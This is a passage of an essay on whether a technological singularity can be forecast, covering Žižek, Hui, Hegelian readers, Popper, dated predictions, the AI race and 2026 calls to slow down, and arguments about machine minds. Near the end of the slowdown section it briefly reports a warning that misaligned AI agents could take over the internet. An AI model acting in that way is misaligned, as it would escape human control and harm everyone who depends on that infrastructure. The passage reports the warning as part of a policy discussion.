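In *The digital police state*, the Slovenian philosopher Žižek (2019) describes the singularity as a "global space of shared awareness" that would arise if machines linked people's brains directly. This version does not require any machine to become cleverer than a human. He returned to the subject in *The Apocalypse of a Wired Brain* (2020) and in a book, *Hegel in a Wired Brain*. The Italian edition's title refers to a "posthuman brain", which a reviewer for Doppiozero calls misleading because the book is about ordinary brains connected to one another.

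Žižek starts from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company. Musk has said that two people with such implants could exchange concepts without words, a sort of "consensual telepathy". This assumes that thoughts are complete before we put them into words and that language only distorts them. Žižek replies that people often find out what they wanted to say by saying it. He cites Hegel's observation that small children like to draw in colour but later prefer a plain pencil. Hegel thought that giving up colour allowed the children to express more. Žižek also mentions the scene in *Four Weddings and a Funeral* in which Hugh Grant's character stumbles through a declaration of love. The stumbling makes the declaration convincing, and it would be lost if the thought were transmitted perfectly.

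Žižek makes a similar argument about freedom. Sam can imagine shouting at his boss because imagining it has no effect. If his thoughts acted directly on the world, or if a machine could adjust them, he would lose the distance that lets him try out an idea before deciding what to do. Musk says users would have to will any transmission, but Žižek points out that the device would read processes in the brain, which nobody is aware of while thinking, so users might not know whether they were connected. A warning light would help only if they could trust whoever controlled it.

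Žižek doubts there would be a single shared mind. If someone linked a torturer's brain to his victim's, the two experiences would clash. He therefore suggests a patchwork of limited connections, which raises the question of who would decide what people share. He thinks even someone whose feelings and memories had dissolved into the common space would keep a bare "I", able to hold itself apart from everything passing through it. This distance would be a source of both suffering and hope. His claim about this "I" seems hard to test, because a self without experiences of its own would have little to report.

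A rare natural case provides some evidence about partial sharing. Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins joined at the head, have a bridge of tissue between their brains, and their family reports that each can sense some of what the other sees and tastes. Yet they have distinct personalities and quarrel like other sisters. Žižek could answer that there is still plenty of distance between them, but the case does suggest that a self can survive with less distance than most of us have.

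He leaves the science open, calling it "dubious, for the time being". He considers the objection that experience depends on a body and its surroundings, so that copying someone's brain activity would not reproduce their experience. He finds this inconclusive, because surroundings have to register in the brain before they affect experience. In an essay for The Philosophical Salon, he warns that dismissing the wired brain as an illusion can be a way of avoiding the threat.

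Sometimes, though, he writes as if the matter were settled. In the 2019 essay he says that we have no choice about entering the singularity, and that it is too late to destroy the machines because nobody knows how far secret services and corporations have got. But not knowing what they have built is not evidence that such a link exists. He has a much stronger case for the conditional claim that if it did exist, people could not count on remaining who they are.

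A blog post about the 2020 paper, *Has Žižek lost his mind or is he just lost in space* (2020), credits Žižek with showing that the singularity is "bad metaphysics". This is a fair criticism of the promise that people could merge their minds while keeping everything they value about being separate. Like Hayles's objection to uploading, it does not apply to Good's ultraintelligent machine.

### Loops that absorb surprises

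Hui, a philosopher from Hong Kong who first studied computer science, finds Hegel's logic in the machines themselves. In *Cybernetics for the Twenty-First Century* (2019), an interview with the media theorist Geert Lovink, he describes recursivity as a spiral-like loop in which each round differs from the last. A clock repeats the same movement, and a grain of sand can stop it. A spam filter, by contrast, can improve when it meets something unexpected. If a fraudster finds a new way to misspell "free money" and a user marks the message as spam, the filter adjusts and catches the next one.

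Hegel describes thinking in much the same way. Thought meets something that seems foreign, finds an order in it and returns to itself changed. *Hegel and AGI* (Frisch, 2022), a thesis that draws on Hui's *Recursivity and Contingency*, explains why Hui sees a danger here. On Hui's reading, Hegel's system ends up closed, because once reason has recognised itself in everything, nothing is left outside that could change it. If machines that work by this logic cover the planet, they could form one technical system with one way of knowing, which humans would no longer understand. Hui calls this the Omega Point, a term he takes from Teilhard, but he wants to prevent it.

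He told Lovink that philosophy must "negate the totalizing tendency" that is now entering technology, from social credit systems to superintelligence. His alternative is technodiversity. Different cultures have had different ideas of how technology fits into nature and morality, and he thinks these could still lead to different technologies. In *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, he says that China's modernisers have spent 150 years embracing the Western idea of technology as a means of dominating everything else.

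Huawei offers a small test of this hope. In 2019, as the United States was cutting the Chinese company off from American technology, Hui asked in the interview whether it would develop its own operating system or only "another version of Android coded in Chinese". Huawei has since released a system without Android's code, but phones that use it do much the same things as other phones. Perhaps technologies converge because customers and competitors want similar things, in which case a different philosophy would not be enough to make them diverge.

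Hui (2024), in *Machine and Sovereignty*, counts Hegel among his "philosophical adversaries" and gives a historical reason for doubting him. For Hegel, mind puts itself into external things and then takes them back with a better understanding. Hui draws on a 1914 speech by the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who blamed the war partly on machines that had enlarged humanity's body faster than its soul could grow. In Hui's terms, people had failed to take back what they had made. If mind can fail in this way, even a powerful new technology need not bring it closer to knowing itself. Hui also sees AI strengthening nation-states at least as readily as it unites the planet.

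Other readers deny that Hegel's system is closed. Frisch cites the philosopher Karen Ng, who thinks Hegel's logic stays open to life and nature, and Reza Negarestani, who calls the singularity a confusion. Negarestani treats the attempt to build AGI as an inquiry into what any mind needs. In his view, people fear that machines will replace them because they take their present ideas of "human" and "machine" as fixed. This argument may help people who worry about the definition of humanity, but it does much less for those who worry about losing control to a machine, since that could happen under any definition.

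A reply to Hui in e-flux (2026) identifies a simpler weakness in the comparison between Hegel and computers. "Recursive" and related words describe several different things. In the theory of computation, a recursive function refers to itself. For example, the factorial of 5 is 5 times the factorial of 4. In a brain, earlier activity influences later activity, and in a thermostat, the room's temperature feeds back to the control. These structures correspond in some ways, but the reply denies that they therefore share an essence, or that greater formal power moves a machine towards consciousness or freedom.

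### The argument from Tehran

Sheikholeslam and Rezaee (2026), in *Logic after Human*, make the strongest claim of these readings. They begin with other Hegelians, such as Richard Dien Winfield, who deny that machines can have minds. According to Sheikholeslam and Rezaee, these critics argue first that machines are not alive, and second that machines have at most what Hegel called understanding, which applies fixed concepts, and lack reason, which can criticise and change concepts.

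They answer the first by saying that Hegel thought of life as a way of being related to oneself, not as a special substance. They compare this with the view of the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, for whom a living thing is a network of parts that keeps producing the network that produced them. This definition doesn't require carbon or cells, but it does require more than feedback, which even a thermostat has. A cell makes its own membrane and enzymes, whereas a data centre still depends on people. The definition therefore allows for living machines, but present machines don't meet it.

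They answer the second argument by saying that Hegel rejected any firm boundary between understanding and reason. They add that quantity can turn into quality, so enough data and computing power might produce a leap from understanding to reason. They cite *More Is Different*, a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that large systems have properties that their parts lack. But Anderson also held that nobody can predict these properties simply by extending what is known about the parts. His argument gives them a reason to expect something new from very large computers, but not to expect consciousness in particular.

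Marx accused Hegel of turning ideas into an independent subject and wanted to bring philosophy back to human beings. But in his notes on machinery, Marx wrote that the machine takes over the skill of the master craftsman while the worker becomes its attendant. Sheikholeslam and Rezaee conclude that Marx had unintentionally moved Hegel's mystery from the Idea to the machine. This is an ingenious reading of Marx but a weaker argument about machines, because the power loom had no aims of its own, and a weaver who had to keep pace with it was serving the mill's owner.

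Last, they appeal to quantum physics. A quantum object has some properties only in relation to a measurement, and they take this as a sign that matter contains what Hegel called negativity. They consider quantum computing the necessary route from human to artificial subjectivity. But quantum physics applies to the atoms in a stone too, so it cannot explain why computers in particular should become conscious. They cite a post on a personal website for the link between quantum computing and superintelligence. Also, the AI systems that produced so much mathematics in 2026 ran on ordinary chips.

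Even if every reply to the critics succeeded, Sheikholeslam and Rezaee would have shown only that Hegel's philosophy allows for machine minds, which is worth knowing if one accepts Hegel. They would still need to show that such minds must appear, and their arguments from Marx and quantum physics are too weak to do so.

### Whether a necessity without a date is a forecast

The four positions differ so much partly because they concern different events:

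| Reader | What the singularity would be | What Hegel contributes | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | A new level of order made of machines and networks | An account of how shared ideas help to produce it | Before 2050, from computing trends |
| Žižek | Brains linked in a shared awareness | A question about what would be left of the self | None |
| Hui | One technical system with one way of knowing | The logic that people should resist | None |
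| Sheikholeslam and Rezaee | Machine reason that goes beyond the human | A proof of necessity | None |

Žižek and Hui offer warnings, which can be useful without a date. The lack of a date matters more for a claim of necessity. Sheikholeslam and Rezaee ask at what juncture artificial intelligence becomes real, but their answer is a stage in Hegel's logic, which does not correspond to any year.

A prediction without a date can be very informative if it gives a rate. Nobody can say when a particular atom of uranium-238 will decay, but half the atoms in a large sample will do so in about 4.5 billion years, so a physicist can calculate the odds of decay for any period and test them. The Tehran argument gives neither a date nor a rate. Its defenders could still hold it if no singularity had happened by the year 3000. It is still a forecast in the thin sense that it predicts an event, but nobody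 could use it to decide whether to prepare this decade or leave the preparation to later generations.

They give up even this thin forecast when they write that the singularity is not a future event. Perhaps they mean that it is a change, already centuries old, in how reason, tools and matter are related. If so, they are interpreting history, and one could accept the interpretation without expecting machines to do anything new. But they also say that we stand on the threshold of the singularity, and they end by urging people to think about it before it swallows us, and both remarks make sense only if something is going to happen.

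Žižek observes that very different events have each seemed to somebody to complete Hegel's philosophy, which counts against any such proof. Hegel believed that history would reconcile mind with the world it had made. The Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács thought this was right but too early, because the real reconciliation would be the workers' revolution. For Francis Fukuyama it was liberal democracy, and for transhumanists it is the singularity. Even if Hegel's scheme gives people a reason to expect a reconciliation, they cannot use it to identify which event that will be.

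### Philosophy at dusk

Hegel gave a reason not to use his philosophy for forecasting. In the preface to *Elements of the Philosophy of Right*, written in 1820, he said that philosophy always arrives too late to teach the world how it ought to be. He wrote that the owl of Minerva, the Roman goddess of wisdom, begins its flight only at dusk. He meant that philosophers can understand an age only when it is coming to an end.

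This follows from the kind of necessity he was looking for. Suppose a biographer knows that Ruth became a surgeon. He can explain why it mattered that she broke her arm at nine, that she liked the doctor who set it, and that she later failed to get into music college. Looking back, each step seems to lead to the next. But someone who met Ruth at nine could not have worked out that she would become a surgeon. The biographer's explanation may be good, but it depends on knowing how things turned out.

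Hegel followed this rule in his lectures on the philosophy of history, where he called America the land of the future and set it aside for that reason. History, he argued, deals with what has been and what is, and a philosopher has no business with prophecy.

A Hegelian could reply that dusk has come. If the age in which humans were the only advanced intelligence is ending, philosophy can at last understand it. Similarly, Sheikholeslam and Rezaee think that modern humanism has been turning into its opposite since the Renaissance, but that people can recognise this only now, on the threshold of the singularity.

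The reply is consistent with Hegel, but it assumes that the age is ending, which has to be shown by evidence about machines. Lukács and Fukuyama also thought they were living at the end of an age. Even if the evidence is good this time, Hegel's method would help philosophers understand the human age that was closing, but it would not make them better than anyone else at predicting what comes next.

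## Whether the course of technology can be predicted

Hegel thought that philosophers could understand an age only as it was ending. Karl Popper went further and argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that no scientific method can predict the course of history. He was thinking of politics, and dedicated the book to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in inexorable laws of history. But his argument depends on the growth of knowledge, and a singularity would consist largely of new knowledge.

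### What nobody can know until later

Popper wrote in the preface that he had at last refuted historicism "for strictly logical reasons", a claim quoted in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on the argument. It has five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can tell us how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we cannot predict the course that history will take.
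4. So no theory of history can do for historians what physics does for astronomers.
5. So historicists are attempting something impossible.

Popper's argument depends mainly on its second step, the claim that we can't predict the future growth of scientific knowledge. Suppose an engineer in 1940 predicts that someone will invent the transistor in 1947, and explains exactly how it will work. She has then invented it herself, seven years early, so her prediction is false. Popper also had a more formal proof, which covers calculating machines as well as people. A predictor needs time to work out its own future results, and he argued that it can't finish before it has the results anyway.

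Popper accepted that some social predictions are possible. Economists can predict what will happen under given conditions, and a demographer can estimate how many 80-year-olds Japan will have in 2050, because those people are already in their fifties. His argument applies only where new knowledge could change the outcome. For example, a cure for ageing would change the demographer's estimate.

One can object that the first step is itself a general claim about what drives history, so Popper relies on some historicism himself. Also, "strongly influences" is weaker than "determines", so the third step holds only for the parts of history that new knowledge affects. Neither objection helps singularity forecasters much, because few events would depend more on new knowledge than machines designing better machines.

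### Laws, trends and conditions

Popper's other argument concerns the difference between a law and a trend. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, while a trend occurs over a particular period and lasts only as long as the circumstances that produced it. Popper's example was population growth, which can continue for centuries and then change within a decade. In his view, historicists forget these circumstances, treat the trend as a law, and so turn a conditional prediction into a prophecy.

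Popper also distinguished prophecy from what he called technological prediction. A forecast that a typhoon is coming is a prophecy, though it may be very useful, while a statement of how to build a shelter that will withstand a typhoon is a technological prediction. *Historicism, Science Fiction, and the Singularity* places the singularity on the border between the two, since it would be a product of human ingenuity and also show the permanent limits of human reason. The paper adds that imagining life among superior machines calls for even more scepticism than Popper's. This seems right, because we can't know today what human scientists will discover tomorrow, and if Vinge is correct about the horizon, we might not understand what the machines discover even after they discover it.

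Among the accounts that give history a direction, Kurzweil's is the most vulnerable to criticism, because his law requires a series of inventions that nobody has yet made and leaves out the conditions under which people have kept inventing. *Googling the Future* criticizes him for writing "will" without even a cautionary "may", and compares him with Marx and Herbert Spencer. It also objects on moral grounds, arguing, like the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, that belief in historical inevitability deprives people of a sense of their own freedom.

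The same criticism applies to Shulitski, because he infers an inevitable leap from dialectical laws that specify no conditions. An article in Mises Wire, a libertarian magazine, mentions a possible Marxist defence, that Marx described tendencies and never claimed they were inevitable. But Shulitski can't use this defence without giving up his conclusion, and neither can Sheikholeslam and Rezaee, who claim that the singularity is necessary.

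Popper's argument covers only rational and scientific methods, so Teilhard avoids it, but only because his confidence came from faith. Tipler doesn't confuse a trend with a law, since he tries to derive the behaviour of future life from physical laws, and the main problem is his physics. However, he also predicts that our descendants will learn to turn matter entirely into energy on a cosmic scale, which is a prediction about future knowledge.

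### Snooks's charge against Kurzweil

Graeme Donald Snooks, a systems theorist who works on big history, accused Kurzweil and others of historicism in a 2020 chapter on whether the singularity is a scientific concept or a metaphysical construct. According to Fisher and Severini's summary, Snooks thinks the forecasters' models are too weak to support their conclusions and that a more dynamic model is needed. In *Fresh Look at the Global History*, a review of the volume, Harper (2020) reports that Snooks found the long-term trend to be exponential, not hyperbolic. If so, the historical record doesn't point to any special date.

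Popper would probably have objected to Snooks as well. In *Big History or Big Theory?*, Snooks looks for the "laws of life", partly to make "sensible and useful predictions about the future". He seems to think Kurzweil has a bad theory of history, whereas Popper thought no theory of history could make such predictions.

Snooks also proposed a pattern of acceleration himself, in which, according to *As Big as it Gets*, each great biological or technological transformation took a third as long as the one before. If one took 900 years, the next would take 300 and the one after that 100. The total would stay below 1,350 years however many transformations were added, so the rule implies a date by which infinitely many would have happened. Snooks's rule therefore leads to a singularity unless it stops holding before that date, which would make it a trend in Popper's sense.

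### Predicting a solution before anyone has it

The best reply to Popper is that we can often predict that someone will solve a problem without knowing the solution. An engineer in 1940 could have correctly predicted, without inventing the replacement herself, that something smaller and more reliable would replace the vacuum tube within twenty years.

How far to trust a prediction about technology depends on what people already know. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its planners expected to read all human DNA in about fifteen years, although the machines that would do most of the work didn't exist. Geneticists already had a method that worked but needed to make it much faster and cheaper, and they finished in 2003. When the United States declared war on cancer in 1971, some campaigners hoped for a cure by 1976, but researchers didn't yet understand cancer, which turned out to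 be many different diseases.

A trend is also safer to extend when its mechanism is known. The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth each time the total number ever made has doubled, because manufacturers learn from experience and build larger factories. At that rate, ten more doublings would bring the price down to about 11 per cent of its present level. This would take twenty years if the total doubled every two years, and forty if it doubled every four. The trend doesn't show how quickly the total will double, because that depends on how many panels people buy.

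AI seems to fall somewhere between the genome and cancer in how predictable its progress is. Developers' methods have kept improving as they added computing power and data, but they have no theory of how much a given ability requires. They can reasonably predict that machines will do more kinds of intellectual work if investment continues and the methods keep improving. Popper's argument is compatible with that conditional forecast, but not with an unconditional claim that the singularity is certain to arrive in 2045.

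### A philosophical dispute, or partly an empirical one

Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about transformative AI mainly because they have different philosophies of history and technology. They divide the participants into transformationalists, who believe AI will profoundly change society, and skeptics, who doubt it. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil treat the change as certain, while weak ones such as Bostrom think it likely. Weak skeptics, including Modis and Snooks, will make long-range forecasts but dispute the usual curves. Strong skeptics think such forecasts are impossible or not worth making. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his estimate of AI's effects to the next ten years.

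The weak transformationalists may depend on the strong ones more than they realise. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom rejected the arguments of Vinge and Kurzweil and took his dates from surveys of experts. But the experts may have got their expectations from singularity writers. Fisher and Severini point out that only 31 per cent of the experts approached for one survey replied, and that about 68 per cent of the respondents came from conferences run by the people who made the polls.

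They reduce the dispute to three questions:

1. Is non-biological intelligence possible, and could we tell if we had built it?
2. What length of time is appropriate for a technological forecast?
3. Will innovation speed up, stay level or stagnate?

On the third question, they compare the growth of innovations with the growth of bottlenecks, the obstacles each new advance must overcome. If innovations grow faster, each one makes the next easier and a singularity results, but progress stagnates if bottlenecks grow faster. In their view, none of the three questions is "liable to scientific proof", so governments should consult historians and philosophers as well as engineers.

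The first question now looks more empirical than it did when they wrote this in January 2025. They quote Acemoglu's argument that learning from humans "will not lead to better than human performance". The AI-written papers of 2026 solved problems that mathematicians had not, so he was wrong about at least one field. Computer security is probably another. Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found flaws in widely used software that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). These results don't show whether such systems understand anything, which philosophers such as John Searle doubted.

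Whether the course of technology can be predicted is still hard to answer. Panov, LePoire and colleagues, in *Introduction. Evolution and Singularity*, find it somewhat paradoxical that rapid change, which often limits decisions to the next five years or so, has led researchers to study the whole of cosmic history. Their methods give very different dates. Korotayev's fit puts the singularity in 2029, but Harper mentions a model in the same 2020 volume that puts it in the year 3930. Modis, also a contributor, calls forecasting it "pure speculation".

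The results of 2026 are only partly relevant to the third question. Fisher and Severini cite economists who found that research productivity halves about every thirteen years. At that rate, a country would have to double its number of researchers every thirteen years to keep progress steady, and it would eventually run out of people. AI systems could fill the gap, since a company can copy them. This makes stagnation less likely in fields where machines can already do research. It doesn't show that innovation will keep speeding up, because AI systems may still have to wait for experiments.

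### The record of dated forecasts

Adams, whose forecast is the oldest, assumed that the length of each phase of history was the square root of the previous phase's length. Starting with 300 years of mechanical technology up to 1900, he got about 17 years of electricity and then about four of a final phase, which would bring thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000, the limit would come in about 2025. But the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. If Adams had counted the 300 years as 3,600 months, the electrical phase would have lasted 60 months, or five years, and thought would have reached its limit in 1905, before he wrote the essay.

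Becker (2025), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of the book *More Everything Forever*, quotes Kurzweil's wording. Set beside the others, Kurzweil's two forecasts are the most specific:

| Forecaster | Wording | What has proved right | What was wrong or is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Thought reaches its limit in 1921 or "about 2025" | Knowledge has grown enormously | Both dates have passed, and thought has not reached a limit |
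| Good, 1965 | "More probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine will exist "within the twentieth century" | AI now helps to build better AI | The date was wrong; a full intelligence explosion is still open |
| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | It did not happen before 2005 | The later limit is four years away |
| Kurzweil, for 2029 | AI will "do everything that any human being can do" | AI does research mathematics and much programming | "Everything" also includes physical work |
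| Kurzweil, for 2045 | Merging with AI will multiply our intelligence "a billion fold" | Too early to judge | Nearly all of it |

Good's miss counts less against him than Adams's, since someone who calls an event more probable than not should expect to be wrong fairly often. The table also leaves out forecasts that fewer people remember. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work a man can do", and Kurzweil now expects almost the same for 2029. Simon, Good and Adams were all too early, which is a reason to be wary of predicted dates that haven't arrived yet. But three cases aren't many, and none of these forecasters had seen a machine do original mathematics.

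Vinge's forecast may already have come true by his minimum standard, a fast machine that can pass for human, but the real superintelligence he expected has not yet arrived.

### When a forecast helps to cause the event

All these forecasts face a further difficulty, because people who read them may act in ways that change the outcome. Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the Oedipus effect, after the king whose father brought a prophecy about by trying to escape it. A prediction can also prevent the event it predicts. If everyone believed a forecast that share prices would rise for three days and then fall, they would sell on the third day, and prices would fall that day, earlier than forecast.

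Under Vinge's argument from rivalry, the singularity forecast is partly self-fulfilling. Suppose a company must spend $100 billion to compete for superintelligence, and that being first would be worth $1 trillion. If the company cares only about money, it has reason to compete if it thinks its chance of winning is above 10 per cent. A persuasive forecast might raise its estimate from 5 to 20 per cent, and its spending would then make superintelligence more likely. Fisher and Severini conclude that if artificial general intelligence becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed that it was.

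Belief can make a prediction come true only if people are able to bring about what is predicted. A bank can fail because its depositors believe it will, but farmers' beliefs have no effect on the rain. If superintelligence were physically impossible, the race to build it would only waste money.

Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. The numbers below are invented, and show how good each outcome is for one laboratory:

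| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory waits | 3 | 0 |
| Laboratory races | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, the laboratory does better by racing. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1, although both would have got 3 by waiting. Suppose a government imposes a penalty of 2 on anyone who races. Racing then gives 2 against a rival who waits and −1 against a rival who races, so waiting is better in both cases. The penalty still works if inspectors miss some violations, as long as they catch more than half.

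The argument from rivalry shows only that rivals will race under certain rules. People can choose to change those rules, though this may be extremely hard, especially between countries. The argument therefore doesn't show that a singularity will happen if one is possible.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), with 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It supports Vinge's account of the race, saying that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. It also says that nobody can tell exactly how much automated research will speed up progress. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200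 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these tools would be used if slowing down ever became necessary.

John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. In a prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory may privately want a slowdown but still race because it thinks the others don't want one. A public statement can correct that mistake, though it doesn't remove the temptation to cheat.

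Amodei followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed letting outside evaluators work inside each company, coordinating among democracies, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

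There are reasons to doubt that the companies will do what they say. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable", but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doesn't think the industry should be trusted to regulate itself. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's later plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. There is also very strong economic pressure against slowing down. Axios estimates that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, and reports fears that a slowdown by American companies alone would give China the lead.

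In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include risk assessments, audits and speed limits on recursive self-improvement. Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, arguing that the risk depends on what developers and governments do. But he considers stopping AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. He therefore treats the pace and date of powerful AI's arrival as open to choice, but gives much less indication that people could choose whether it arrives at all.

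*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) describes a proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Suppose the first generation takes six months to build, the second three months, the third six weeks, and so on. Without a wait, infinitely many generations would fit into a year, which is singular growth. With a 90-day wait after each generation, a company could complete no more than about four or five in a year, however fast its machines worked. The rule wouldn't prevent superintelligence, because each generation could still be a large improvement on the last, but it would prevent this kind of singular growth if companies obeyed it.

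No such law exists yet, though Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. Vinge thought that rivalry makes restraint hopeless. He will have been wrong if the companies slow down, but if they keep racing while asking someone to stop them, he will have been right about them, at least under the present rules.

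A forecast is harder to judge when it may change what people do. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He published the warning partly to prevent this. If nothing of the kind has happened by September 2027, it may be because companies took more care, or because the danger was never that close.

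## Mind as pattern: what the forecasts assume about intelligence, consciousness and the self

A race to build a superintelligence can succeed only if a machine can be one. Singularity forecasts rely on three claims about this, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. Machines can do all the intellectual work that people do.
2. Machines can be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be one.
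3. A person can survive a transfer to a machine.

We can check whether a machine's proof is correct, but we have no instrument that detects consciousness. Surviving an upload requires more than consciousness, because the conscious being in the machine must also be the same person who was uploaded.

| Forecast | Intellectual work | Consciousness | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's intelligence explosion | Needed | Not needed | Not needed |
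| A successor worth making way for, on Rees's condition | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Kurzweil's merger and uploading | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Tipler's resurrection of the dead | Needed | Needed | Needed |

Writers often conflate these claims. Logan and Braga's collection *AI and the Singularity* (2020) includes an essay whose title calls consciousness "an essential condition for the singularity". Logan and Braga also complain that forecasters ignore most of human intelligence, including joy, humor and judgment. A machine with poor judgment might design bad machines, which would count against an intelligence explosion, but a machine could presumably design good ones without feeling joy.

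### Emulating a brain

The philosopher David Chalmers offers a careful argument for the claim about intellectual work in *The Singularity* (2010):

1. The human brain is a machine, a system of parts that obey laws.
2. People will one day be able to emulate it, which means simulating its inner workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves.
3. An emulated brain would be AI of human level.
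4. So there will be human-level AI, unless something like a war or a decision to stop prevents it.

The third step depends on substrate independence, at least for abilities. Chalmers points out that a simulated computer is a computer, even though a simulated rainstorm is not wet. Intellectual work is like computing, because a correct proof by an emulated mathematician is a real proof, whatever the emulation runs on.

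Most critics attack the first two steps. *Introduction* (Awret, 2012), an overview of a symposium on Chalmers's paper, describes several of their objections. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thinks the brain does not work by computation, and stresses that neurons keep adapting. Francis Heylighen thinks one cannot separate a brain from its surroundings. Arkady Plotnitsky doubts that anyone can simulate physical processes as closely as they like. Chalmers answers in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that a simulation could include both the adapting and the surroundings. He adds that it wouldn't have to be exact, since small differences would matter no more than the background noise in a brain.

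He allows plenty of time for this: the rest of this century to simulate individual cells well, another century for the remaining structure of the brain, and a third for the body and its environment. Kurzweil expected uploading to be possible by 2030, according to Müller's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The emulation argument therefore makes human-level AI look possible but lends little support to Kurzweil's dates. It also matters less than it did in 2010, because developers have since built very capable systems without copying a brain.

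### Skills that nobody can write down

Early AI researchers tried to write human knowledge as explicit rules. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that this would fail, because skilled people mostly don't follow rules. Suppose an experienced nurse sees at once that a patient is getting worse. She probably couldn't tell a programmer what rules she used. The programmer would also need rules for deciding what is relevant, such as that the colour of the patient's skin matters and the colour of the curtains doesn't. Those rules would have exceptions, which would need further rules.

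Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules. Today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from examples, and nobody specifies in advance which facts matter. The computer still follows rules, but they are rules for combining numbers rather than for recognising a sick patient. As Chalmers notes, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system that works without symbolic rules, in which case engineers could build another. His objection therefore explains why AI based on hand-written rules disappointed people, but it mostly doesn't apply to neural networks.

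### Gödel's theorem and the Riemann hypothesis

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas tried to prove that no machine can match a human mind. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025), which argues against Lucas, quotes his main steps. With one step filled in, they are:

1. Every machine is a concrete version of a formal system, a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems.
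2. Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent formal system F that includes simple arithmetic, there is a formula G that amounts to "F cannot prove G".
3. If F proved G, F would contradict itself. So F cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.
4. I can see that G is true, although F cannot prove it.
5. So I am not F, whichever machine F is.

The fourth step is the weak one. I can see that G is true only if I know that F is consistent, and nobody could know this about a program complicated enough to match a mathematician. F can itself prove that *if* F is consistent then G is true, so I have no advantage over it. People also hold contradictory beliefs fairly often, and the theorem does not apply to inconsistent systems.

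Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, later defended a similar argument and suggested that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build machines that use the same processes. Bringsjord also thinks that human minds exceed ordinary computation. Chalmers responds that mice, apes and Einstein might all be ordinary computing systems, and he sees no reason to think that Einstein was near the limit of what such systems can do.

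Mathematics provided a practical test in 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) explains the hypothesis in terms of counting prime numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100, and a formula estimates how many there are up to any larger number. The hypothesis limits how far that estimate can stray from the true count.

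The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean checks whether every step follows from the definitions and earlier results, which is much stricter than asking another AI model whether an argument looks convincing (Yates, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps with several checking programs the next day (Kai Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). In September, OpenAI had announced a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and had also written it in Lean (Computational Complexity, *Navier-Stokes and Lean*, 2026).

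Lean is a formal system of the kind Lucas had in mind, so the Riemann hypothesis is within such a system's reach. Lucas could reply that other truths are beyond it, as Gödel's theorem guarantees. But the formulas his argument produces are artificial, and a machine doesn't need to prove them to design a better machine.

Lucas imagined a person seeing a truth that a machine can't prove. The Riemann proof is close to the reverse, because mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but don't yet understand why. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers grew past 250,000 pages, and *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

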